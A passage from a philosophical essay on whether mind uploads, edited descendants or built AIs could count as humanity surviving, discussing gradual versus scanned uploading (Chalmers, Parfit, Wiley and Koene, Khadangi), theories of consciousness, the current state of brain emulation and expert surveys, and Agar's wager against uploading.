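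A chain of recognition might avoid both results. Each generation would need acceptance from the one before it while both were alive. Edited descendants would nearly always pass, because parents rarely deny that their children are theirs. A built AI could pass only if, at some point, living members of humanity had accepted it as one of their own. Martínez Cobo says groups may adopt outsiders, and people who had lived and worked beside an AI for decades might want to adopt it.

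Designers can make machines that win affection easily, and a ruler can make refusal dangerous, so human acceptance of AIs would have to be free and well informed to count. Even then, adoption would settle only whom the group accepted. If humans adopted a million AIs and the last human died a year later, few people would feel that a guarantee of humanity's survival had been kept. If humans and AIs had first shared a common life for five hundred years, opinions would differ much more.

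### What people now say

The first link in such a chain would be people like those alive today, so their opinions have some bearing on the matter. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) addresses it only indirectly. The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, sponsored and published the survey. It covered 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that an AI should make clear that it is artificial and should not claim experiences it lacks. Offered two general approaches to AI, 80 per cent preferred one in which AI serves people and does not replace them, while 10 per cent preferred fast progress with few heavy rules.

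The first result suggests that most American voters would object to a chatbot's saying "we humans". It reveals little about uploads, because if an upload is the woman who got married, she isn't claiming an experience she lacks when she says she remembers her wedding. The second result is hard to interpret because the preferred approach also included human control, privacy, protection for children and legal liability for companies, so a respondent who looked forward to uploading could have chosen it. The published summary mentions no question about uploading or altered descendants.

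A poll meant to inform a survival guarantee would need separate questions on whether respondents would upload themselves, whether they would let other people do it, and whether they would count the result as human. A man might refuse to upload and still treat his uploaded brother as his brother. The answers might also change quickly once people knew an upload personally.

### Verdicts on the six cases

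The table compares three versions of the criterion. The first accepts the successors' own claim to be part of humanity. The second also requires that existing members of humanity freely accept them. The third adds a requirement, modelled on the rules for peoples and tribes, that the successors belong to a community that has continued without a break from ours.

| Case | Own claim | Claim and acceptance | Claim, acceptance and continuous community |
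|---|---|---|---|
| Edited descendants | Yes, unless they reject the label | Yes, in nearly every family | Yes, unless they have cut themselves off |
| Scanned upload | Yes | Depends on family and friends | Yes, if the old ties continue |
| Gradual upload | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| Digital-born person | Yes | Yes, once people accept uploads | Yes, if such a community raises it |
| Merged mind | Yes, if it still thinks of itself as human | Only while there are others to accept it | Not if it is alone |
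| Built AI | Yes, if its makers design it to say so | Only if people adopt it | Not when new, perhaps after a long shared life |

People would probably accept a gradual upload as the same person more readily than a scanned one, even if the two ended up physically identical. Scanning would leave a body to bury, while a wife who saw her husband every day during a gradual replacement would have no obvious point at which to stop recognising him.

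## Whether gradual change counts where abrupt change does not

Suppose a survival guarantee counted a husband as alive if he was uploaded by gradual replacement, but as dead if he was uploaded by scanning. The only ground for the difference would be how he became an upload. Whether the way a change happens matters to survival is also a question for whole populations. Humanity has changed enormously since the Stone Age, and almost everyone agrees that it has survived. But if a tribe of hunter-gatherers had gone to bed one night and people like us had woken up in their place, many would say that the tribe was gone.

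### Why slow replacement seems safer

Slow replacement resembles things that already happen to us. Our bodies replace much of their matter over the years. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that doctors and family then simply say the patient survived. In the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, the owners replace the ship's planks one at a time. Most people call the result the same ship, but would call a duplicate built from scratch a new one.

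Scanning, by contrast, looks like copying, because engineers could run the same scan on several computers. In *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism*, Weber (2025) denies that this rules out survival, partly because he finds it plausible that one person could become several distinct people. Wiley and Koene add that a version of in-place replacement could also leave the original brain unharmed and produce a duplicate. If the mere possibility of a duplicate ruled out survival, it would rule it out for both methods.

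### From one neuron to the whole person

The best-known argument that slow replacement preserves the person comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines tiny robots entering a brain. Each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour, and then takes its place. The argument depends on his assumption that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

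Before Chalmers can ask whether the patient is still the same person, he has to show that the patient is still conscious. As the robots replace the brain, consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade out or stay as it was. If it vanished suddenly, it would have to do so when a single neuron or something even smaller was replaced, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white while telling everyone how blue the sky looked, because his behaviour never changes. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but they also bump into things. Chalmers's patient would function perfectly and be badly wrong about his own experience, which Chalmers finds hard to take seriously. He concludes that consciousness most probably stays. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents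 the same reasoning as an induction, one silicon chip at a time, and calls it a common challenge to theories on which the mind is not purely physical.

Chalmers then asks whether the patient, Dave, is still the same person. Suppose the robots replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. After one month he is surely still Dave, and replacing another one per cent would not turn him into somebody else. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, then by the transitivity of identity, the wholly artificial Dave of month 100 is the same person as the original Dave.

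A critic of this conclusion could say that Dave died in a particular month. Chalmers would divide that month's one per cent into smaller and smaller portions, until the fatal step was the replacement of a single neuron. But neurons die in everyone's brain, so if losing one could kill a person, ordinary life might be killing us without our knowledge. Another critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades out over the hundred months. Chalmers replies that the everyday replacement of matter in our brains would then be slowly killing us too.

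Chalmers next speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over a hundred months, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over a few hours, especially if he stays conscious throughout. Replacing one neuron would not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, so a single stream would run from beginning to end, which Chalmers considers an extremely strong basis for saying that the same person is there afterwards. The hours can then shrink to minutes and then seconds, until the whole brain is replaced at once. Chalmers admits that the case becomes less secure as the portions grow, because replacing a large one might break the stream. But he finds it hard to see a difference in principle between a few seconds and an instant.

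Chalmers does not fully accept this conclusion. If engineers uploaded Dave without harming him, there would be two conscious beings, and it would be natural to say that the biological one was Dave and the digital one was not. It is then unclear why destroying the biological one should make the digital one Dave. Chalmers thinks the best way to resist the speeding-up argument is to say that the person survives because of the intermediate stages, in which the brain is part old and part new. He leans towards thinking that people would survive a sudden upload, but would hesitate to undergo one. He is reasonably confident that they would survive a gradual upload, and certain that it is the safest kind.

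That last claim can be true even if speed makes no difference to survival. Someone unsure which theory of survival is correct does better to choose the procedure that counts as survival under more theories, and a ruler could favour gradual uploads for the same reason.

### The case that speed is irrelevant

Wiley and Koene work on brain preservation and emulation and hope that uploading will succeed. They argue against people who accept slow replacement but reject scanning while granting that both would produce exactly the same brain. To connect the two procedures, they imagine an intermediate one in which a microscopic device settles beside each neuron and observes it, and then all the devices take over at once when somebody flips a master switch.

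Wiley and Koene think scanning differs from the master switch only in distance, since the new brain is across the room instead of beside the old one. They quote the objection of the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that something similar happens in slow replacement, because a device cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces and so sits roughly 10 to 100 microns away. Over some 86 billion neurons, these gaps add up to between about 860 and 8,600 kilometres, far more than the few metres across an operating theatre. They also find it suspicious that people call a distance safe when it is too small to see and fatal when it is large enough to notice.

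The master switch differs from slow replacement only in rate, and even slow replacement would involve many neurons every second. The devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. Even at the one per cent a month that Chalmers imagines, they would replace more than 300 a second. If slow replacement preserves the person and instant replacement does not, there must be either a rate at which survival suddenly stops or a range of rates at which the result is part old person and part new. Wiley and Koene find both options arbitrary because the finished brain is the same at every rate. Since nobody could detect the supposed change, they prefer the simpler theory that there is none.

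Wiley and Koene distinguish this argument from the ancient paradox in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand, never finds the grain that makes the difference, and ends up calling a single grain a heap. They reply that everyone agrees from the start that a heap differs from a grain. But the argument is about whether a slow upload differs from a scanned one, so nobody can assume that it does.

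They conclude that both procedures should be judged the same way, and they recommend that the verdict be survival. Corabi and Schneider accept something close to this equivalence, but the problems they see in sudden uploading also make them pessimistic about gradual uploading.

### Parfit's combined spectrum

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a range of operations that surgeons might perform on him. At one end they do nothing. At the other they destroy his brain and body and make, from new matter, a replica of the film star Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. In the operations between, they replace some of his cells with new ones, and the more they replace, the more the result resembles Garbo in body and mind. He calls this the combined spectrum because physical and psychological connections weaken together.

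Parfit is alive at the near end of the range, and the person at the far end is not him, but no single step seems to make the difference. If there were a sharp borderline, replacing a few more cells would make the difference between life and death, although the patients on either side would be almost exactly alike and nothing could reveal where the line was. Parfit thinks it more plausible that the question "Would that be me?" is empty in the middle of the range, since someone who knew exactly which cells and memories remained would already know everything. Weir offers a case closer to uploading, a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half of someone's brain with powerful silicon circuits. On Parfit's view, whether the person who wakes up is the same depends on how much continuity we decide to require, and that decision will be partly arbitrary.

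Each of Parfit's operations happens in one go. If the surgeons instead turned a patient into Garbo in small steps over thirty years, he would pass the test of overlapping chains throughout, like the people whose psychological links technicians replaced overnight. Only the slow version passes, though both versions have the same result. Wiley and Koene's argument does not cover this case, because it concerns a procedure where the finished brain still holds the patient's own mind. But it is hard to see what the patient gains from the slow version, because Garbo replaces him either way.

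### Whether each state produces the next

A thing's history can matter even if it leaves no mark on the thing. If a forger copied a Vermeer atom for atom, no laboratory could tell the two canvases apart, but Vermeer would have painted only one of them. When Wiley and Koene appeal to simplicity, they assume instead that a difference nobody could find in the finished brain is no difference.

Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that the two procedures do differ in their history, because they differ in immanent causation. This is causation in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states, as opposed to one thing acting on another. During gradual replacement, the partly artificial brain keeps causing its own next state. In scanning, the brain affects a scanner, whose data then guide the construction of something else. Weber therefore thinks it is rational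 to expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning.

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a paper on AI consciousness, Khadangi (2026) proposes a more detailed condition of this sort, that a process continues only if its later states arise from its earlier ones through an unbroken chain of physical causes. Its matter can change, it can move to other hardware, and it can pause and resume, provided that the relevant state physically carries over. Having a backup does not break the chain, but the chain does break if the process ends and is then rebuilt solely from that detached record.

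Khadangi offers this as one of four conditions for deciding which physical process, if any, could be a subject of experience. Khadangi calls it a conjecture that whatever meets all four is conscious. Applying the condition to uploaded people is a further step, but it gives fairly clear results.

| Procedure | What carries the mind across | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | The rest of the working brain | Yes |
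| Master switch | Devices running alongside the neurons | Yes, if the neurons' last states set the devices' first states |
| Freezing a brain, then reviving it | The frozen brain itself | Yes |
| Destructive scan | A stored description | No |
| Moving a running upload to another computer | The live process | Yes |
| Shutting down an upload and restoring a backup | A stored description | No |

A gradual upload passes Khadangi's condition and a scanned upload fails it, as many people would expect, but the difference is whether the handover is live, not how long it takes. A live handover could pass even if it took a millisecond, while a scan would fail even if it took a century. A gradual upload could also pass for years and then fail the first time an operator restored it from a file. Weir notes that many transhumanists share Kurzweil's hope that "backing ourselves up" will eliminate most causes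 of death. On Khadangi's condition, the person would still die, and the restored backup would be a successor.

In twelve trials on four language models, Khadangi saved a running model's state, ended the program and loaded the state into a new one, which reproduced the original computation exactly every time. This shows that the chain can break without any change in what a system does. It does not show that the break matters, and anyone who agrees with Parfit that continuity is enough whatever its cause will say that it doesn't matter.

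The condition is also hard to apply in some cases. A frozen brain and a file on a disk are both inactive physical objects that hold what is needed to restart a mind, yet the brain counts as the original at rest and the file as a description. That distinction is clear enough for a brain, but for software that operators routinely copy from one chip to another, it could depend on what they count as part of the process. Khadangi's definition also requires only one causal path running through the system. Read literally, it might let surgeons keep a walnut-sized piece of brain working and rebuild everything else from a file in an afternoon. Requiring a larger piece would help, but somebody would have to decide how large, which raises the heap problem again.

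### A chain rule and an anchor rule

Each generation produces the next through birth and upbringing, even though no child's mind develops out of its mother's states of mind in the way Khadangi's condition requires. A population can therefore change in steps, much as Dave does. Chalmers thinks he would survive having his whole mind enhanced one component at a time, with reasonable continuity at each stage. The equivalent for humanity is a chain rule, under which humanity survives as long as each generation sufficiently resembles the one before it. An anchor rule instead compares every generation with a fixed one, such as ours.

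Suppose that each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's traits and replaces the rest. Every link would always satisfy a chain rule that requires 90 per cent. But the share of our own traits that survives after n generations is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent after 13 generations and 49 per cent after 14. At 25 to 30 years a generation, our descendants would have lost more than half of our traits within 350 to 420 years.

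An anchor rule with the same 90 per cent threshold is far too strict. Our grandchildren would pass at 90.25 per cent, but our great-grandchildren would fail at 86 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would only postpone the failure to the fourteenth generation, even though nothing special happens then.

These figures assume that every trait is equally likely to be lost. If 60 per cent of traits never change and each generation keeps 87.5 per cent of the others, it still keeps 95 per cent overall, so the chain rule gives the same result for both populations.

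| Generations from now | Original traits left if all can change | Original traits left if 60 per cent are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 87% |
| 7 | 70% | 76% |
| 14 | 49% | 66% |
| 45 | 10% | 60% |

Nobody can count human traits like this, and they do not all matter equally, but the arithmetic shows why people find gradual change so hard to judge. Latin turned into French in much this way. Every child along the way could talk to its grandparents, but a Roman soldier and a modern Parisian could not understand each other. Species that evolve into other species also pass a chain rule.

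The chain rule's worst fault, which psychological continuity shares, is that it measures the size of the steps but not the time between them. Uploads that made small edits to themselves every day could therefore pass every test while changing quickly overall. Comparing the population with itself thirty years earlier could prevent this, but a ruler who changed people slowly could still turn them into almost anything over a few centuries.

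An anchor avoids that but needs a date, and a guarantee anchored to 2050 would preserve that year's prejudices too. An anchor works much better if it protects only a few things, and a chain rule could cover the rest. An anchor limited to the capacity to reason and to listen to reasons would have let the Icelanders change their religion and their laws, and it would rule out the oyster-like creatures however slowly engineers produced them.

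Wherever the threshold falls, some cases near it will have no real answer. Weir suggests, for example, that there may be no answer to whether England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 was the same nation as before. A guarantee may still need a numerical threshold, as a speed limit does, but it would be absurd for a population to lose all its protection because a score fell from 51 to 49.

### What slowness may stand in for

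Individuals can change slowly while the population changes quickly, or the other way round. If everyone on Earth began having their brain replaced on the same day, at one per cent a month, each person would change slowly, but no biological brain would be left after eight years and four months. If one per cent of people had their brains scanned and uploaded each year, each person would change suddenly, but the population would take a century to change. People who say that humanity should change gradually seem to mean gradual change in the population, and their reasons probably concern what slow change usually allows.

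One of these is consent. Dave can reconsider many times over a hundred months, whereas someone who lies down in the scanner decides once. But a ruler could put a slow-acting drug in the water supply without anyone's consent, and the people queuing for the scanner might have thought about it for years. It is therefore better to require consent directly, which is fairly easy for adults but much harder for populations, because nobody can ask the unborn. Each of the fourteen generations might also approve its own five per cent change without anyone ever approving the loss of half. A guarantee could require each generation to consider the total change so far, and where it is leading, before approving more.

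Gradual change also gives people a chance to stop, but this protects Dave less than it seems to. In Chalmers's thought experiment he behaves exactly as before at every stage, so he would never report that anything was wrong. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, quotes a respondent who saw the same problem with uploads. A faithful emulation of someone keen to survive by emulation would, by definition, still sound keen. Pausing would help only with noticeable flaws, such as lost memories or a changed temper. Wiley and Koene set such flaws aside, but in a real clinic they would be a very good reason to go slowly.

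Stopping would also not restore Dave's old neurons, since the robots do not keep them. He might not even be free to stop. Chalmers allows that a computer outside the skull could do the work of the replaced parts by radio, and the biostasis survey mentions the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with other interests. If Dave's left hemisphere depended on a company's servers, he would need the company's cooperation to stay as he was.

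Whether a population is changing slowly enough to stop in time depends on how long mistakes take to appear. Suppose the share of newborns with a particular genetic edit rises from zero by two percentage points a year, and the edit causes an illness that begins at forty. By the time the first patients fall ill, 80 per cent of newborns have the edit. A rule could address this directly by requiring society to wait until the first edited people had reached old age before offering the edit widely, and to store unedited embryos or protect a population that had declined the edit. However, people who needed the edit would suffer during the wait.

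The third thing is continued contact between old and new. The brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak has suggested linking a person's brain to its copy, which might get round the problem of continuity. In the blog post *Mind uploading and continuity*, SelfAwarePatterns doubts that this would work as Hodak hopes, but thinks the original might be able to experience both sides. If the link worked, the brain's states would help produce the copy's, so the procedure might meet Khadangi's condition even if the copying was sudden.

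Contact between generations is more ordinary. Parents can teach their altered children, argue with them, and decide whether they still recognise them. If a whole population changed overnight, no unaltered people would be left to do this. A guarantee could require altered and unaltered people to live alongside each other for a lifetime before any change became universal, but it could not reasonably force anyone to remain unaltered for the sake of that contact. If everybody wanted the change, the requirement would delay it for decades, and many people hoping to upload would die before they could.

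If a guarantee directly secured consent, the chance to stop and continued contact, a limit on the speed of change would add little in principle, but it would still be useful in practice because outsiders can check it. A ruler who controls the clinics, the courts and the newspapers can fake a population's consent, but would find it much harder to hide that half the population had changed in five years.

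## Whether an upload is anyone, and whether it is the same person

Gradual and scanned uploads both end as a program running on a computer, and there are two separate reasons to doubt that a person could survive in that form. The program might have no experience at all, even when it reminisces about its wedding. Or it might have a full mental life but be a new person, who began when the program started running and is wrong to think that the wedding was hers.

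Doubt about whether an upload is conscious and doubt about whether it is the same person have very different implications for a survival guarantee, though people often treat them as one because the person who was uploaded is dead if either doubt is correct. If everyone uploaded and the programs were not conscious, the result would be normative extinction. If the programs were conscious but new people, everyone would have died but left successors who remembered their lives.

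### The case that organisation is enough

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature wince, complain and avoid what hurt it. On this view, an emulation with the same pattern of causes and effects as a brain would feel pain in the same circumstances. The best-known argument for this conclusion is Chalmers's thought experiment in which a brain's neurons are replaced one by one.

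Another argument that an emulation would have experiences starts from why people talk about theirs. When a woman says that her coffee smells wonderful, signals in her neurons move her lips, and a faithful emulation would make the same remark because of corresponding signals. If her experience helped cause the remark, whatever played the same role in the emulation would seem to be an experience too. An opponent can reply that something may have the same effects as an experience without being one. But the opponent must then explain what experience contributes to the brain, if the emulation works equally well without it.

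Some scientific theories of consciousness are functionalist in spirit. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. If that is right, an emulation that shared information in the same way should be conscious on any hardware.

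Even if functionalism is true, an emulation might not be conscious, because it might leave out something consciousness depends on. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs as central and unresolved. Candidates include chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and brain cells other than neurons.

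### The case for a living body or a particular structure

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for thought. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply to those people pass in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for manipulating symbols, understands nothing either, and that simulating thought no more produces thought than simulating a volcano produces an eruption.

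Whether a simulated mind would really think depends on whether thinking is more like adding or more like erupting. A simulated calculator really does add, but a simulated volcano burns nobody. Functionalists think a mind is more like the calculator, while Searle thought it was more like the volcano. His Chinese room thought experiment does not settle the question, but it does show that good answers alone are weak evidence of understanding.

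According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a physical system is conscious to the extent that it affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others at any moment, whatever program is running, so supporters of the theory predict that even a perfect emulation on such a machine would have practically no experience. Chips whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do might be conscious. If the theory is right, two machines could give identical answers to every question while only one felt anything. The theory also implies that some simple grids of logic gates, which do nothing intelligent, would be conscious, and many critics think this refutes it.

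A third group of theories ties consciousness to life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that brains exist primarily to keep bodies alive, and that emotions and moods are how a brain perceives its body's condition. In the strictest versions, only something that has to maintain itself to exist can be conscious. Engineers could give an upload a virtual body with simulated blood sugar, but nothing would die if the number fell to zero unless someone had written the program that way. Patients whose breathing, feeding and kidney function all depend on machines can still be conscious, so consciousness doesn't require a body to do all its own upkeep. But those patients are still made of living cells, so they don't refute the strictest versions.

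| Theory | An exact emulation on an ordinary computer | The same emulation on chips wired like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism, including global workspace theory | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle's view | Not conscious merely because it runs the program | Conscious only if the chips share the powers by which brains cause experience |
| Integrated information theory | Practically no experience | Probably conscious |
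| Theories that require life | Not conscious | Not conscious |

No theory in the table favours the ordinary computer over the brain-like chips, so anyone unsure which theory is right should prefer the chips. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that some people in the field already think an emulation might need such hardware.

### What anyone can emulate now

Whichever theory is right, nobody can yet emulate a person, or even a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which produces the same behaviour as a brain by reproducing its internal causes, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer.

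The table draws mostly on their report, which describes the field as of September 2025, and adds the fly work of 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Best map of the wiring | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete, for about ten animals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Some eye movements and responses to a moving scene |
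| Fruit fly | About 166,700 in the male's brain and nerve cord | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits, and a few behaviours in a virtual body |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked out of some 16,000 cells | Nobody's brain in particular, only tests of whether computers can cope with the scale |

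A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect and at how many points. Researchers slice a dead brain very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice. People then correct the errors. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fly's whole brain based on such a map. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) explains that the model added little to the map. Every neuron had the same properties, and the strength of each connection was the number of contacts multiplied by a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. Yet when the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

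In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a version of this model, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual fly that walks, feeds and grooms itself. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), the software turns events such as dust on the antennae into currents in sensory neurons and lets the activity spread through the network, repeating this every 15 milliseconds. A handful of output neurons control walking direction and speed and extend the mouthparts. A separate model, which the team says is still in development, supplies the fly's vision. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* adds that Eon had published the older brain model's code but not the new code that joins it to the body. So outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the emulated brain.

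The male fly's connectome appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026, after ten years of work. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so one map now covers the route from brain to muscles. Proofreading alone took 44 person-years, according to the Chinese report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (新智元, 2026). Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had the network steering a fly around the game Minecraft, and flies playing other games soon followed. Mineault, a neuroscientist, says nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most of them did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for instance, had learned one track and could not play others.

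Eon told reporters that it hoped to emulate a mouse within two years. The mapped cubic millimetre is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, current projects aimed to map ten cubic millimetres. Storing images of the whole brain would take about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Researchers also have to record what the neurons do, because a map does not show how strong a connection is or how quickly it acts. They can record about a million mouse neurons at once, roughly one per cent of the total.

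Flies are also a misleadingly easy test case for uploading people. Mineault points out that fly brains closely resemble one another and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning determines much of what the mammalian cortex does. A model that ignores a particular fly's history may therefore still behave like a fly, but a model of a particular woman that left out her history would not be her. Nobody has yet shown that any of these models retains something the scanned animal had learned.

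One difficulty is that nobody is sure where the brain stores memories. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists, who largely agreed that memories have a physical basis that could outlast the brain's activity but disagreed about what it is. Of 21 biostasis practitioners, 17 accepted that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths. A direct test would be to teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain and see whether the emulation also avoids it.

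### Experience without survival

If emulations of people eventually passed such tests and functionalists were right about consciousness, everyone would agree that each emulation was somebody. They could still disagree about whether it was the person who had been scanned. On a psychological view of identity it could be, while animalists would say that the person died when the scanner destroyed her brain.

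A post on the blog Practical Ethics raises the problem of copies by suggesting that uploading a brain is similar to an embryo splitting into identical twins. About one early embryo in 200 splits this way. Neither twin has the better claim to be the original, as with the two people in Parfit's imagined surgery, so perhaps two new embryos have replaced it.

If that is right, uploading ends the individual, but the example also shows that this may matter little for humanity. Nobody thinks twins are less human because an embryo ceased to exist when they began. Nobody mourns the embryo either, though people would mourn a woman who had a life and did not want it to end. A guarantee that present people will themselves survive therefore has to include a position on whether an upload is the same person. A guarantee only that humanity will continue could leave that question open and let each person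 decide whether to take the risk.

### What the experts think

Three recent surveys bear on these doubts, but they sampled very different people.

*Practitioner forecasts* reports a survey of people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival. Of the 46 invited, 22 replied between April and June 2025. The question was whether a whole brain emulation, done as well as possible, would genuinely revive them, with their experience continuing. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would and three leaned that way, together 73 per cent. Four mostly or fully expected that it would not, one leaned that way and one was unsure. The researchers recruited through a conference and professional contacts, and several of them run or work for preservation companies. People who thought emulation was death would also be less likely to choose this career. The field's customers seem optimistic too.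 In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today.

Academic philosophers are much more pessimistic. In the PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020, 1,017 philosophers answered a question about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of these, 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2 per cent towards death. They had no obvious financial interest in the answer. But only 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and the rest may have thought differently. Most who completed it identified with the analytic tradition of English-speaking philosophy.

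Respondents to the same survey also considered a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, and 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent death. The rebuilt traveller has an ordinary living brain, so doubts about computer consciousness do not arise, and anyone who chose death presumably thought the rebuilt person was someone new. The extra 14 points for death in the uploading case may come mostly from people who doubt that an emulation would be conscious. This is only a rough estimate, since fewer philosophers answered the uploading question, and that question did not specify whether the replacement was sudden or gradual.

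*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) comes closest to isolating the question of whether an upload would be anyone. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 50 per cent probability that someone will have created one by 2050. As a group, respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be trained AI systems.

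Caviola and Saad warn that they probably over-sampled people who find digital minds plausible or important. For comparison, only 39 per cent of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27 per cent rejected it. The questions differ, and the philosophers answered before chatbots became common, so over-sampling may explain only part of the gap between the two surveys.

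### Agar's wager

People might have to decide whether to upload while experts still disagree this much. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that they should refuse. He calls his argument Searle's Wager and models it on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite.

Agar sets out four outcomes. If you refuse to upload, you live whether or not computers can think, and you can still have any enhancements that leave your brain intact. If Kurzweil is right that computers can think, you only miss greater enhancements by refusing. If you upload and Kurzweil is right, you gain a longer life, a much better mind and freedom from disease. If you upload and Searle is right that computers can't think, you die and a machine without consciousness takes your place. Agar thinks a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right makes uploading irrational,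 even for someone who argues confidently for Kurzweil's view. He applies this to gradual replacement as well, and says people should stop before electronic circuits replace the brain as the main basis of their minds.

Unlike Pascal's wager, Agar's has no infinite prize, so it depends on the probabilities and values involved. If uploading has a 20 per cent chance of failing and death counts as zero, uploading has the higher expected value whenever the uploaded life is worth more than 1.25 times the life you would otherwise have. Kurzweil promises far more than that, so on expected value alone, Agar has to hold that the uploaded life would not be much better. His view that radical enhancement offers goods that humans have little reason to want would support this. People can also reasonably be more cautious than this calculation implies. Few healthy adults would accept a one in five chance of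 dying tomorrow in return for living a third longer.

The wager also covers only the first doubt, because Agar assumes that a conscious upload would be you. If you are 80 per cent sure that the upload would be conscious and 70 per cent sure that, if so, it would be you, your chance of surviving is 56 per cent. The uploaded life would then have to be worth nearly 1.8 times your present one for uploading to be worthwhile. There is also a 24 per cent chance that you would die but leave behind a conscious person with your memories, which some people would value much as they value leaving a child.

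In *Searle's wager*, the philosopher Levy objects that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide action, because it forbids too many things, including driving to work. He also thinks uploading is less likely to kill than Agar supposes. IEET notes, in an account of the debate, that Levy takes no position on whether uploading would be rational. His first objection defeats a wager that needs only some chance of death, however small, but not one that starts from 20 per cent, since nobody would drive to work at those odds. The dispute then depends on how likely uploading is to kill, which the wager was supposed to make less important.

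A dying person has much less to lose. Agar acknowledges that someone about to die of cancer could choose uploading, which might kill them, over certain death. He sets the case aside because he expects that by the time uploading exists, medicine may have cured ageing and most diseases, and the people considering it could have centuries of healthy life ahead. That depends on which technology comes first, and nobody knows. If somebody has six months to live and an upload could give her fifty years, uploading gives her more expected years as long as its chance of preserving her exceeds one per cent. Practitioners of biostasis intend to preserve people after legal death, when refusing would not give them any more life.

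Sometimes refusing to upload is also risky. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a thesis arguing that people can survive uploading, begins with a patient who has only hours to live after a car crash. Doctors offer to upload her mind to a computer that will control a new body, or to attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain. If she thought she had a 56 per cent chance of surviving the upload, and the surgeons put her chance of surviving the transplant at 30 per cent, Agar's own reasoning would favour the upload.

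### What could settle either doubt

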